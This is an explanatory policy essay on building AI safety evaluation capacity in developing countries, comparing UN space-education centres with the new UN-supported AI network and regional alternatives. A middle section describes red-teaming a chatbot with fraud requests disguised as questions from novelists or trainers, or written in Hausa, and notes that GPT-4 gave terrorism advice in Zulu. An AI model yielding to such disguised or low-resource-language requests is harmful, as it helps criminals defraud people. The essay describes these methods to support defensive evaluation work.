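# Could UN-affiliated regional centres, modelled on the UN space centres, build lasting AI safety evaluation capacity in developing countries?

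## The UN space centres and the work of AI safety evaluation

There are six UN-affiliated regional centres for space science and technology education. The first opened in India in 1995, and others followed in Morocco, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico (one centre with two campuses), Jordan and China. A UN-affiliated regional centre is a teaching and research institution that bears the UN's name by agreement but has its own governing board and gets most of its support from its host country. The UN intended the centres to give developing countries experts who would stay and teach others, which its short workshops had not done.

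Many of those countries now face a similar shortage in artificial intelligence. They use AI systems built by foreign companies and have few people who can test them for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before a ministry or a bank relies on them. Regional AI centres modelled on the space centres could help. How much they would help depends on what it takes to test an AI system and on what the UN does for a space centre, which is less than the name suggests.

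### From workshops to centres

The UN set up its Programme on Space Applications in 1971. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) in Vienna runs the Programme, which has taught through workshops for most of its history. It had organised more than 150 workshops for about 8,000 people by the end of 2000, according to the United Nations' *Regional centres for space science and technology education* (2000), a status report to member states. Most of the workshops covered remote sensing (the study of land, water and crops from satellite images), satellite communications, satellite meteorology, or space and atmospheric science.

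In March 1992, for example, 60 experts from 21 countries and three international organisations met in Quito for a five-day workshop funded by the Japanese government (United Nations, 1992). They concluded that the countries of the region should share the cost and running of a satellite receiving station in Ecuador. Five days is long enough to reach a conclusion like that, but not to learn how to process the station's images, let alone how to teach the subject at a university.

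Between 1985 and 1989, the UN Programme on Space Applications held four meetings, in Ahmedabad, Mexico City, Lagos and Dundee, on how developing countries could build their own space expertise. According to the United Nations' *Regional Centres for Space Science and Technology Education* (1998), participants concluded that this took long and intensive education. In a personal article also titled *Regional Centres for Space Science and Technology Education*, Hans Haubold, an official of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), dates the resulting project to 1988, though the status report of 2000 gives 1990. He describes the centres as the only part of the Programme that led to lasting institutions. The Programme continued to hold workshops. More than forty years after it began, UNOOSA put the total at roughly 300 courses, workshops and conferences, with funding for over 18,000 participants.

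Two UN General Assembly resolutions gave the centres their mandate. The Assembly adopted the first, resolution 45/72, *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1990), without a vote on 11 December 1990. The resolution endorsed a recommendation that the UN should lead "an international effort to establish regional centres" in existing educational institutions in developing countries.

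UN officials have read that wording strictly. They reasoned in the 1998 United Nations report that, because the resolution limits the UN to leading the effort to establish centres, a centre's governing board must take over every decision once the centre opens, leaving the UN as an adviser. They also argued that the states of a region know their own needs and resources better than officials in Vienna do. On this reading, the UN neither runs a centre nor is responsible for it. The resolution could be read more loosely, since a mandate to help found a centre does not forbid helping it afterwards, and the Office has paid for some students' travel.

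The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 50/27 on 6 December 1995, five weeks after the Indian centre opened. In the printed text, *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1996), the Assembly endorsed affiliating the centres to the UN "as early as possible". It expected affiliation to bring them recognition, a better chance of attracting donors, and academic ties with space institutions at home and abroad. Another paragraph calls for regional training centres to get their funding "through financial institutions". Neither passage commits money from the UN's own budget, and the Assembly was relying on the UN's name to attract funding from others.

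### How a centre comes into being

Countries offer to host a centre, and the UN sends experts to inspect the proposed institution and review the offer. In 1993 such missions visited Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal and Zimbabwe in Africa, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico in Latin America. A mission in 1994 went to China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand. According to UNOOSA's *Regional Centres for Space Science and Technology Education*, the UN then used the experts' reports to identify the most viable location in each region. However, Africa got two centres, one teaching in French and one in English, and Brazil and Mexico became joint hosts.

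The legal agreements come next, and the Indian centre shows who signs them. On 1 November 1995, ten states in the region, including Nepal, Sri Lanka, Kazakhstan and Nauru, signed the agreement that created the centre. India also concluded a host-country agreement, in which a state gives a centre legal status, privileges, premises and staff. India's agreement opened three national institutes to the centre, one in Dehradun and two in Ahmedabad. The chairman of the centre's board and the director of the Office signed the affiliation agreement with the UN on 7 May 1996, when the centre had been open for six months and its first course had begun. Centres in general are affiliated through a memorandum of understanding with the Office, according to UNOOSA's page on the Chinese centre, *Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia*.

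The states that sign the founding agreement form the governing board, which sets the centre's policy. The Indian centre's board had grown to 15 member countries by the end of 2007, with the UN as an observer. Boards also deal with money. In December 2025, the Jordanian centre's board approved a budget for 2026, according to *Space Science Regional Center Holds Board Meeting in Amman, Approves 2026 Budget* (2025) from Petra, Jordan's news agency. An advisory committee of experts reviews the teaching and the equipment. In India, a UNOOSA representative chaired this committee, according to the Office's *Capacity-building in space science and technology* (2008), a booklet on the first four centres. The UN therefore has the most influence over what a centre teaches, and little over its staff and money. The Nigerian centre began teaching in 2000 without a full governing board, although the board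 was meant to come first.

The time needed to set up a centre has ranged from 21 months in China to about fourteen years in Jordan. According to RCSSTEAP's *History*, the Chinese centre's own chronicle, China proposed its centre to a UN subcommittee in February 2013, and the parent committee approved it in June. Beihang University passed the UN's evaluation that September, China's premier approved the plan in March 2014, and the centre opened with its board's first meeting on 17 November 2014. Brazil and Mexico received their mission in 1993 and signed their agreement on 11 March 1997, but UNOOSA (2012) lists their centre as inaugurated only in 2003. According to UNOOSA's *Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education for Western Asia*, a mission visited Jordan and Syria in 1998, UNOOSA announced Jordan as host in 2000, and the centre opened on 29 May 2012. If an AI centre took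 fourteen years to open, the field would have changed from the one its founders had planned for.

| Centre | Official name | Where it sits | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia and the Pacific (CSSTEAP) | Indian Institute of Remote Sensing, Dehradun, with two institutes in Ahmedabad | 1 November 1995 |
| Moroccan | African Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology in French (CRASTE-LF) | Mohammadia School of Engineers, Rabat | 24 October 1998 |
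| Nigerian | African Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in English (ARCSSTE-E) | Ile-Ife, on the campus of Obafemi Awolowo University | 24 November 1998 |
| Latin American | Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Latin America and the Caribbean (CRECTEALC) | One campus in Brazil, one in Mexico | 2003 (agreement of 1997) |
| Jordanian | Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education for Western Asia (RCSSTEWA) | Royal Jordanian Geographic Centre, Amman | 29 May 2012 |
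| Chinese | Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia and the Pacific (RCSSTEAP) | Beihang University, Beijing | 17 November 2014 |

### Nine months away, a year at home

All the centres start from a common model curriculum that educators drew up at a UN meeting in Granada in 1995. It was revised at a second meeting in Frascati, Italy, in 2001, and the UN published the result in its six official languages. The curriculum is based on the physics, mathematics and engineering that universities everywhere teach, rather than on any particular satellite or mission (Haubold 2003, *Education curricula of the UN-affiliated regional Centres*), so it goes out of date slowly.

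Students spend the first nine months of the course at the centre, with two or three months on a module that everyone takes and the rest on one of the four specialities. They then go home and spend a year on a project that applies what they learned. (The Moroccan centre allows fifteen months for the project.) At the Indian centre, students receive a postgraduate diploma for the nine months, and those who also complete the project can receive a master's degree from Andhra University.

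The UN intended the centres for experienced professionals. Under the 1998 design, applicants needed a master's degree and five years of relevant work, or a doctorate and three. In practice, the Indian centre asked for a master's degree in science or a bachelor's in engineering. The ideal student was a university teacher or government scientist with a post to return to. Under the UN's 1992 plan, returning students would introduce space subjects at their universities and work on national development programmes, so that each student's training would eventually reach many more people.

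For that to happen, the graduates needed work in the field, so the design required the governments that sent them to start projects using the new skills, provide equipment, plan each person's career, and keep returning students in suitable, properly paid posts for at least three to five years. This was a sensible condition, perhaps the most sensible in the scheme, but an adviser cannot force a ministry of agriculture in another country to keep its promise about a graduate's salary.

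### What an AI safety evaluation involves

AI safety evaluators test an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or failing safeguards, then judge what the results mean for its use. For example, a central bank in West Africa might want to know whether a popular chatbot would help criminals empty mobile-money accounts, which many people there use on their phones instead of a bank account.

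The evaluators begin by choosing a specific risk, because "fraud" is too broad to test. They might test whether the chatbot will write convincing scam messages in Hausa and whether it will help plan a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a new card. Choosing the risk needs almost no computing, but it does need a fraud investigator who knows how thieves work, someone who knows what current AI models can do, and access to recent cases, which banks and phone companies do not readily share.

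Then they write the test tasks. They might draft 200 requests, each in English and Hausa. Some are blunt, and others are disguised, for instance as questions from a novelist or a trainer of bank staff. They add 50 harmless requests that look similar, such as a customer asking how to spot a scam, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This work requires fluent Hausa speakers who know something about fraud, and such people are rare. The evaluators also have to keep the tasks private. Once a test is public, a developer may train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and a good score is then only weak evidence that the model is safe.

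Next, the evaluators run the model. A chatbot can give a different answer each time, so they send it each request five times and collect 2,500 answers. One programmer with a laptop and a modest budget can do this if a company offers the model through a paid online service. If it is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the evaluators can run it themselves but must find the computing power, or compute. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to store them at the usual two bytes each, so it needs at least two AI chips of the common 80-gigabyte size. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and need at least fourteen times the memory at the same precision.

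The type of access also determines what evaluators can learn. Through the online service, they test the model together with the company's filters. The company can change either without notice, and it may well suspend an account that has sent 200 requests for help with fraud. With the weights, evaluators can repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model, or train the safeguards away to find out what the model can do without them. They cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. The space centres could get their raw material more easily, because most states that launch weather satellites let anyone within radio range receive the data free, as the United Nations noted in 1998. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent in AI to that freely available data.

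Two reviewers then score each answer as a refusal, a vague reply or real help, and discuss any they score differently. At two minutes an answer, this takes each reviewer about 83 hours. A second AI model can do the scoring faster, but people must check a good sample of its scores by hand, and it will score Hausa answers poorly if it doesn't know the language well.

The last step is to judge what the scores mean. If the chatbot gave real help at least once in five tries on 4 of 200 English requests (2 per cent) and 30 of 200 Hausa requests (15 per cent), the likely ranges would be about 1 to 5 per cent and 11 to 21 per cent. Chance would not explain that gap, and the safeguards would clearly be weaker in Hausa. The result may still matter little to the bank if thieves already send messages just as good. It may also understate the risk, because a determined thief might try fifty times where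 the evaluators tried five, and do far better. The bank might press the developer for a repair, warn the phone companies, or decide that the chatbot adds little to existing fraud. A statistician can help with the ranges, but the decision needs people who understand both fraud and AI, and an official with the authority to act.

*Education and Training in Space Science and Technology* (1998), a United Nations background paper for a UN space conference, distinguishes training, which teaches a person to carry out a set task by an accepted method, from education, which equips a person to form independent opinions and set priorities. A few weeks of training is enough to teach someone to run a ready-made AI test and report the score. Choosing which risk to test for and judging the result require education in the UN's sense, which a short course is unlikely to provide.

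Fraud in a chatbot is also an easy case to test. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, evaluators give it software tools and a sealed-off practice network and let it work for hours while security specialists watch. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists and strict secrecy about the questions and answers. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop methods for doing so, spend much of their effort on these tests. A new regional body does not have to start with them and probably should not.

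### What would count as lasting

The central bank could hire consultants to run its fraud test once. Lasting evaluation capacity means having a local body that, after its founding grant ends, still has skilled staff, steady funding, models to test and someone who uses its results.

Keeping skilled staff means that a colleague can design the next test when the person who designed the Hausa one leaves for a better-paid job. Steady money is income that recurs without a new appeal each time and covers salaries and compute as well as the building. A board-approved budget is a start, but it does not guarantee payment. Having models to test means having the permission and processing power to test the systems that people in the region use, including next year's versions.

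The remaining condition is that someone needs the evaluation results to make a decision, such as a regulator who can demand changes, a ministry choosing between two products, or a central bank with a fraud problem. This condition is the easiest to forget because a centre can operate for years without meeting it. A regional centre that trains hundreds of people and publishes steadily may deserve funding as a school, and some of its papers may be very good. But it would not amount to evaluation capacity if no decision about an AI system depended on its findings.

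## The case for UN-affiliated AI centres

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a network of affiliated AI centres in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body's members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but they served in a personal capacity and could not commit any government to the plan.

The proposed network would link "collaborating, United Nations-affiliated capacity development centres" that would share experts, compute and data for training AI models. The centres would teach public officials how to govern AI. They would also help researchers and social entrepreneurs who wanted to use AI on a local problem, such as crop disease, but lacked powerful enough computers. These users could get time on another centre's machines, borrow a trainer, take an online course or win a fellowship at a university or technology company.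 The network would also include sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out AI tools before release.

Each region would ideally have at least one or two centres. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would handle strategy, partnerships and affiliation, and would help centres find spare computing time. Universities and companies could affiliate through the nearest regional centre or through an international organisation supporting the network. The members did not specify what a centre would sign or who would govern it. They wanted the network to stimulate national and regional expertise, and they warned against gathering hardware, talent and data in one place. The UN would have much the same role as it has with the space centres, connecting institutions that others run.

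Safety testing is a small part of this plan. The members wrote that "safety testing and other governance methodologies" would have to be part of the hands-on training, so someone building a farming chatbot at a centre would learn to check it for harmful advice. They did not ask the centres to test other people's models or report the results to a regulator. They came closest to this in describing the proposed Global Fund for AI, which could pay for shared safety-testing tools so that small users had less checking to do themselves. The first AI safety institutes were less than a year old at the time, which may explain why the members said so little about public testing.

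### How the Global Network of Centres began

In the same month, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and used it to ask the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity-building, a broad term that includes both data centres and training. António Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Among other things, he invited states to create "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offer them to a "United Nations-supported network".

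The change from "affiliated" to "supported" may matter. The UN signs an agreement with each space centre it affiliates, but UN officials can start or stop supporting an AI centre without signing anything.

Saudi Arabia and Kenya accepted the invitation at an event in New York on 23 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Several other governments, including those of China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago, agreed to explore setting up such centres, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025). Cisco, Oracle and the online WorldQuant University offered to help with skills training.

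Most of the likely members already existed. Saudi Arabia had its International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), India had the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and China had the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The University of the West Indies had an AI centre that served campuses in five Caribbean countries. Kazakhstan's centre had not yet opened.

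Representatives met in Chennai, India, that November, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), and in Dakar at the end of January 2026. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, a former member of the Advisory Body, told a session of the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February that about six centres had adopted a cooperation framework in Dakar. At the same session, recorded in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), an Indian official listed 14 countries that had nominated institutions. Six were in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

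The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. The African Union and institutions from 12 countries signed the framework at the opening, according to *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026), from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Ten of the countries were on the February list, and Cambodia and Germany were new. The Fudan centre did not name Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, or Trinidad and Tobago among the signatories.

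Accounts of the network's size differ. The Fudan centre counted 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations in all. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* reports that 19 countries and organisations signed at the ceremony, which is probably a confusion between membership and signing.

The network took about 21 months to go from recommendation to launch, roughly as long as China needed to open its space centre and far less than the fourteen years Jordan needed. Denmark's technology ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, told the February session that she was "almost a little scared" by the pace and that Europeans would have taken longer. Speed is an advantage in AI, but the founders could move quickly partly because they did not have to find premises or negotiate a treaty, the steps that give a space centre its legal existence.

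### What members share

Institutions join through their governments. Germany's Federal Foreign Office nominated the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a research institute in Berlin (HIIG, 2026). Brazil's ambassador for technology named two federal universities, in Pernambuco and Rio Grande do Sul. Most members are universities, research centres or civil-society organisations. A laboratory that had annoyed its government would presumably struggle to join, which could matter if its work was to test systems that the government had bought.

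Each centre fills in an "offer sheet", a list of services it can provide to the others. At a forum in Shanghai in July, Joseph Muliaro Wafula, director of the Africa Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in Kenya, described what seems to be the same thing, called a "contribution list". According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), he said members would use the list to match resources with needs, and that Kenya was among the first places to put it into practice.

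A centre in Guinea that wanted to test a chatbot in Fula, which people also speak in Senegal, could look for Fula speakers on the Senegalese centre's sheet and for computing time on an Indian centre's. This would save it a good deal of money and trouble if those centres had offered them. But members might find it easier to offer places on courses they already run than scarce computing time or their best researchers' hours.

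The members plan a blueprint to show countries without a centre how to set one up. They asked the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which supports the network, to write the first draft. In February, Ndiaye described this as the next step, while members were still deciding what form the offer sheet would take.

The network's governance is also unfinished. The Fudan centre led the planning of an interim secretariat and the drafting of operating rules. The Berlin institute HIIG calls the network "self-governed" in its project description, *AI Capacity-Building*, and lists helping to build the network's structures among its own tasks.

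### Teaching or testing

The members' best-known work so far is teaching. Abdurrahman Habib, who leads ICAIRE, told the February session that 6,000 women from 86 countries had taken its Women Elevate programme in the past year. The 26-hour online course leads to Microsoft's AI-900 certificate, an introductory qualification in AI concepts and Microsoft's cloud services. Habib put the completion rate at more than 89 per cent, though that figure must exclude most of the 29,000 women who had registered. In Kenya, more than 300 women at the foreign ministry have taken a version for public servants.

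This is useful work on a large scale, but passing the course would not equip someone to design the Hausa fraud test, and it isn't meant to. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras told the same session that he wanted people to have the "capacity to use AI to do whatever you want to do better".

Some members work closer to evaluation. Fudan's centre has developed training on AI ethics and security governance for officials and researchers from developing countries, and has run a workshop with the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on AI safety across borders. In July, the centre presented Mirror 2.0, an AI system built by several Fudan institutes that helps ethics committees review research, including medical uses of AI. HIIG trains local experts to assess how AI applications affect the common good and sustainable development. A ministry could use this kind of evaluation, but it concerns a system's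 effects on society, and an expert could do it well without finding out whether the model's safeguards fail in a language such as Fula.

The Global Network of Centres currently presents itself as a place to learn about AI. Its announced plans cover joint courses, wider access to computing and data, and academic exchange, but not AI safety evaluation. Member universities, especially one as large as IIT Madras, may well have researchers who do such evaluations, and the universities could list this among the services they offer. Kenya also belongs to a separate network of governments that compares evaluation methods, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, and could pass on what it learns there.

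The governments that nominate its members probably want it that way. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026).

### Why supporters expect centres to work

The argument for centres has four premises:

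- The effects of workshops fade, so a country needs institutions that teach year after year.
- Existing institutions last longer than new projects, so the UN should build on universities and research centres.
- A shared UN name gives those institutions a standing that they would not have alone.
- Countries too small to support a centre of their own can share one.

If all four are true, regional centres are a sensible way to teach AI. They would build evaluation capacity only if they also tested models and somebody acted on the results.

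Supporters state the first premise in different ways. In *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作*, an article in China's *People's Daily*, Wan (2026) calls for moving from short courses abroad to a steady local supply of trained people. The Advisory Body objected to "disjointed projects" that address skills, compute and data one at a time, and preferred a chain of centres that would work on all three at once.

Yet the UN's 2025 financing report states that more than 87 per cent of graduates of a five-module course for policymakers, run by Germany's development agency, GIZ, "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is weak evidence against the premise that the effects of workshops fade, since governments probably send officials on such a course because they are already writing a strategy. A strategy is also a single document, which a few people can finish before they change jobs. A testing team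 has to keep choosing risks and judging results as new models appear, so the premise is more convincing for evaluation than for much of what the network teaches.

The claim that existing institutions last holds for the universities themselves, but less clearly for the units inside them. Fudan has taught since 1905 and IIT Madras since 1959, and neither is likely to close because a grant runs out. Fudan's AI governance centre, however, opened only in July 2025. GIZ is funding HIIG's part in the network for ten months, from 1 June 2026 to 31 March 2027. If the funding then stops, HIIG will still exist and its researchers will keep what they learned, but they will have other projects to work on.

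The benefit of the UN's name is harder to measure. The financing report presents the UN as impartial and able to bring governments, companies and universities together. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told African researchers in 2025 that "we need a networked approach to capacity-building", according to *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) by the think tank Research ICT Africa. That account describes the UN's role as that of a "supportive facilitator". At the launch, a Chinese diplomat promised to help the network find more partners, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The UN's involvement could help with evaluation, since a regulator might trust a test from a UN-supported centre more than one from a neighbouring state's laboratory, and a developer might answer the centre's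 letters more quickly.

But most of this has not happened yet. Germany, India, China and Saudi Arabia have all joined, so the UN can evidently bring together governments that disagree on many issues. However, no American institution signed in Geneva, even though American companies build many of the models that people in the members' countries use. A centre that found a weakness in one of those models would have to approach the company without an American partner in the network.

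The case for pooling is the strongest of the four, particularly for testing. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the panel found large gaps in how well AI systems perform in many underrepresented languages, and that safeguards are easier to get around in some languages with little training data. Test questions written with native speakers would let countries check for both problems themselves. Many of these languages are spoken in more than one country, so Guinea and Senegal could share one set of questions in Fula, with some changes for dialect, instead of each writing its own.

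Many small countries would struggle to do this alone. By the UN's count, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and a government without a strategy is unlikely to have a budget for testing. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who represented Ethiopia's centre at the February session, said the network would let members "lean on our neighbors not to be left behind".

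Testing AI models takes far less compute than training them, so even a modest centre could serve several countries. Supporters cite the Advisory Body's finding that none of the 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. That shortage is a good reason to share machines for training, but it is a less serious obstacle to testing.

Pooling also increases the risk of leaks, which the supporters do not discuss. Test questions have to stay private, and each additional member with a copy makes a leak more likely. The centres could share methods freely and give the questions only to those running a test, but they would need rules for this, which an offer sheet is not designed to provide.

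The remaining question is who would act on the results. Vilas Dhar, who supports the network and is president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, argued in February that countries need institutions to turn frameworks into practice, and spoke of building "the muscle memory of collaboration". Regular joint tests would be a good way to build it. But the German nomination came from the foreign ministry, whereas the likely users of a fraud test are central banks and regulators, so each centre would have to find those users in its own country.

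### How close the network is to the space centres

| Feature | Space centres | Advisory Body's plan (2024) | Global Network of Centres (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the UN | Affiliation agreement | Affiliation, with a UN AI office as the link | Support from ODET |
| Legal status | Host-country agreement | Not specified | Members keep their existing status and sign a cooperation framework |
| Governing board | Representatives of member states | Not specified | Self-governed, with an interim secretariat and rules in preparation |
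| Area served | A region, or a language group within it | A region, with one or two centres in each | Mainly the member's own country, with services offered to others |
| Curriculum | Model curriculum common to all centres | Online courses, with no common syllabus | Joint courses planned |
| Length and award | Nine months, then a year's project; a diploma and sometimes a master's degree (Indian centre) | Fellowships and online courses | No common degree; the Saudi course takes 26 hours and leads to a Microsoft certificate |

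The Advisory Body's plan resembles the space centres in several ways. Its members used the word "affiliated", wanted centres in every region, and kept the UN's office small. They also preferred to build on existing institutions, as the General Assembly had done for space in 1990.

They seem to have drawn these ideas from models other than the space centres. They wrote of a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and machines. A footnote on earlier UN efforts to build expertise lists the UN University, the World Health Organization's academy in Lyon and a fellowship for disarmament officials, among others, but not the space centres. HIIG is drawing on its experience as a co-founder of a network of internet research centres. The comparison with the space centres therefore comes from outside these projects. It fits the 2024 plan fairly well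 but the 2026 network rather poorly.

The biggest difference between the two is that the Advisory Body envisaged one or two centres serving a whole region, while in the network each government nominates its own national institution. The planned blueprint would help more countries set up theirs. Governments therefore don't have to compete to host a regional centre, but a country with only a few AI researchers could end up with a small centre instead of a share in a good regional one.

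One member, ICAIRE, does look like a space centre. The Saudi newspaper Okaz notes that it is a Category 2 centre of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. UNESCO gives that status to institutes that work under its auspices but are not legally part of it. ICAIRE therefore has the backing of a host state and a formal tie to a UN body, which it had before the network existed.

The curriculum would be the easiest feature in the table to copy. The UN's financing report already suggests that countries develop a core AI curriculum together, and the space centres' first common syllabus took a single meeting to draw up. The AI network's members could draft a syllabus for evaluation at their next meeting, without waiting for a treaty, a board or a building. They could then find out which members have people who can teach it.

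## The case for regional task forces, national institutes and research networks

A common syllabus would produce people who can test AI models, but somebody has to employ them afterwards. Several rival proposals start with the institutions that would do so. One would create a task force under a regional body, another relies on national governments, and a third links existing research groups. China has also led the founding of an international organisation and promised its own training. All of these can go ahead without UN affiliation.

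### A task force for Africa

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) set out the fullest regional plan in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in May 2025, a month after a summit in Kigali endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries that promotes digital development, created the Council.

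Part of their case rests on language. AI models make more false claims and have weaker safeguards in African languages than in English. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism in response to prompts in Zulu. Newer models may well refuse the same prompts, but South Africa cannot know that until someone tests them.

The main argument for acting regionally is speed. Recent recommendations allowed 12 to 24 months or more for building AI governance in a single country, which Wiaterek and colleagues thought too slow. One regional group could start sooner, and dozens of governments would not have to compete for the same few specialists.

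In the first of the plan's two stages, the Council would convene a temporary working group of African experts who already study AI safety. They would advise the Council, draft a common African position on AI risks, and speak for it at international meetings. The group would be based at the Council but free to work with outsiders.

A permanent task force would follow, to make sure that AI models used across Africa met the region's safety standards. It would also study how AI risks appear in particular countries, because governments there have too little research to base their rules on. As countries built their own testing units, the task force would leave local evaluations to them and become a forum for exchanging methods.

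Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the Council to build on existing groups. They named the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, Action Lab Africa, and the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety. Building on these groups is the plan's main practical advantage, since the first staff would not need nine months of teaching.

The proposal leaves the Council to decide who would host the task force, how independent it would be, and how closely it would work with regulators. A task force at a university could publish what it liked, but a central bank might never read its work. A task force that worked alongside the ministers on the Council would have their attention, but might find it awkward to report that one of them had bought an unsafe system.

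### What the Council has done since

Smart Africa's board, which President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs, formally established the Council in November 2025. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), more than 400 people had applied to join. Seven of the 15 members are the technology ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include two specialists in African-language technology and senior staff of Google, Microsoft, the telephone company Orange and the Gates Foundation.

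The Council's members can get things done, and its seven ministers are a better audience for test results than most research groups have. But two members work for companies whose models a task force would have to test. The Council could still create one, provided that it gives the evaluators enough independence to publish results those members dislike.

The Africa AI Council first met in person in Barcelona in early 2026, alongside the mobile-phone industry's annual trade fair. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reported progress on coordinating policy, building skills and finding partners, but named no specific decision.

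On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help the Council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Policymakers, researchers and company leaders will work in short sprints, each on one question that a working group has chosen, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

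Nineteen months after the Brookings proposal, the Council has six working groups, none with safety or security in its name. The governance group could take up the subject, and a sprint would be a decent way to decide which languages a first safety test should cover. But the task force is still only a proposal. Wiaterek and colleagues had themselves expected the Council to put innovation first and avoid heavy regulation.

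A smaller bloc, such as the East African Community, could host a testing team instead of the Council. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that the bloc's ministers were considering a draft common strategy. A handful of neighbours might agree on a team more easily than 40 governments would, although they would have fewer specialists to choose from.

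### Southeast Asia's safety network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has gone further, at least formally. Its digital ministers endorsed a Malaysian plan for a regional AI safety network in January 2025. Malaysia then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK*, by MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian public body that hosted the work. On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating the network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE.

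Members of the ASEAN AI Safety Network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary, and the network's work will not bind governments. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the leaders left the ministers to work out the operating rules and a "sustainable funding model".

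The ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council described a plan for a governing council of senior officials to direct the secretariat and for the headquarters to open in early 2026.

The network's launch seems to have slipped. In *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, a speech in Shanghai on 18 July, Kao (2026) promised only that it would be "formally established within this year". In November, according to *ASEAN* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, the Vietnamese service of Russia's state news agency, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security. Japanese support could help with the network's funding, which the leaders had left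 undecided.

Of the alternatives, ASEAN's looks most like a UN space centre. It has one host country, a secretariat, and a council of officials from the member states. In some respects it resembles a space centre more closely than the UN's own Global Network of Centres does. The biggest difference is that ASEAN wants a place to coordinate policy and research, whereas the UN wanted the space centres to teach.

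Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a panel in New Delhi in February at which Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, asked for an institution that would outlast the governments that founded it. He also asked for the means to enforce standards, so that they were not merely "strong on paper", and for experts who could anticipate the risks of the next generation of AI. A permanent secretariat would help the network outlast its founding governments. The network is voluntary and cannot enforce standards itself, so each member would have to write them into its own law.

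Southeast Asia has unusually good reasons to test AI models, and knowledge to offer those who already do. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) points to the criminal groups that run online scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. By one UN estimate, hundreds of thousands of people work in such centres, many of them victims of trafficking. A realistic test of whether AI helps these groups has to account for how they operate and what limits them, and people in the region know more about both than researchers in London or San Francisco do.

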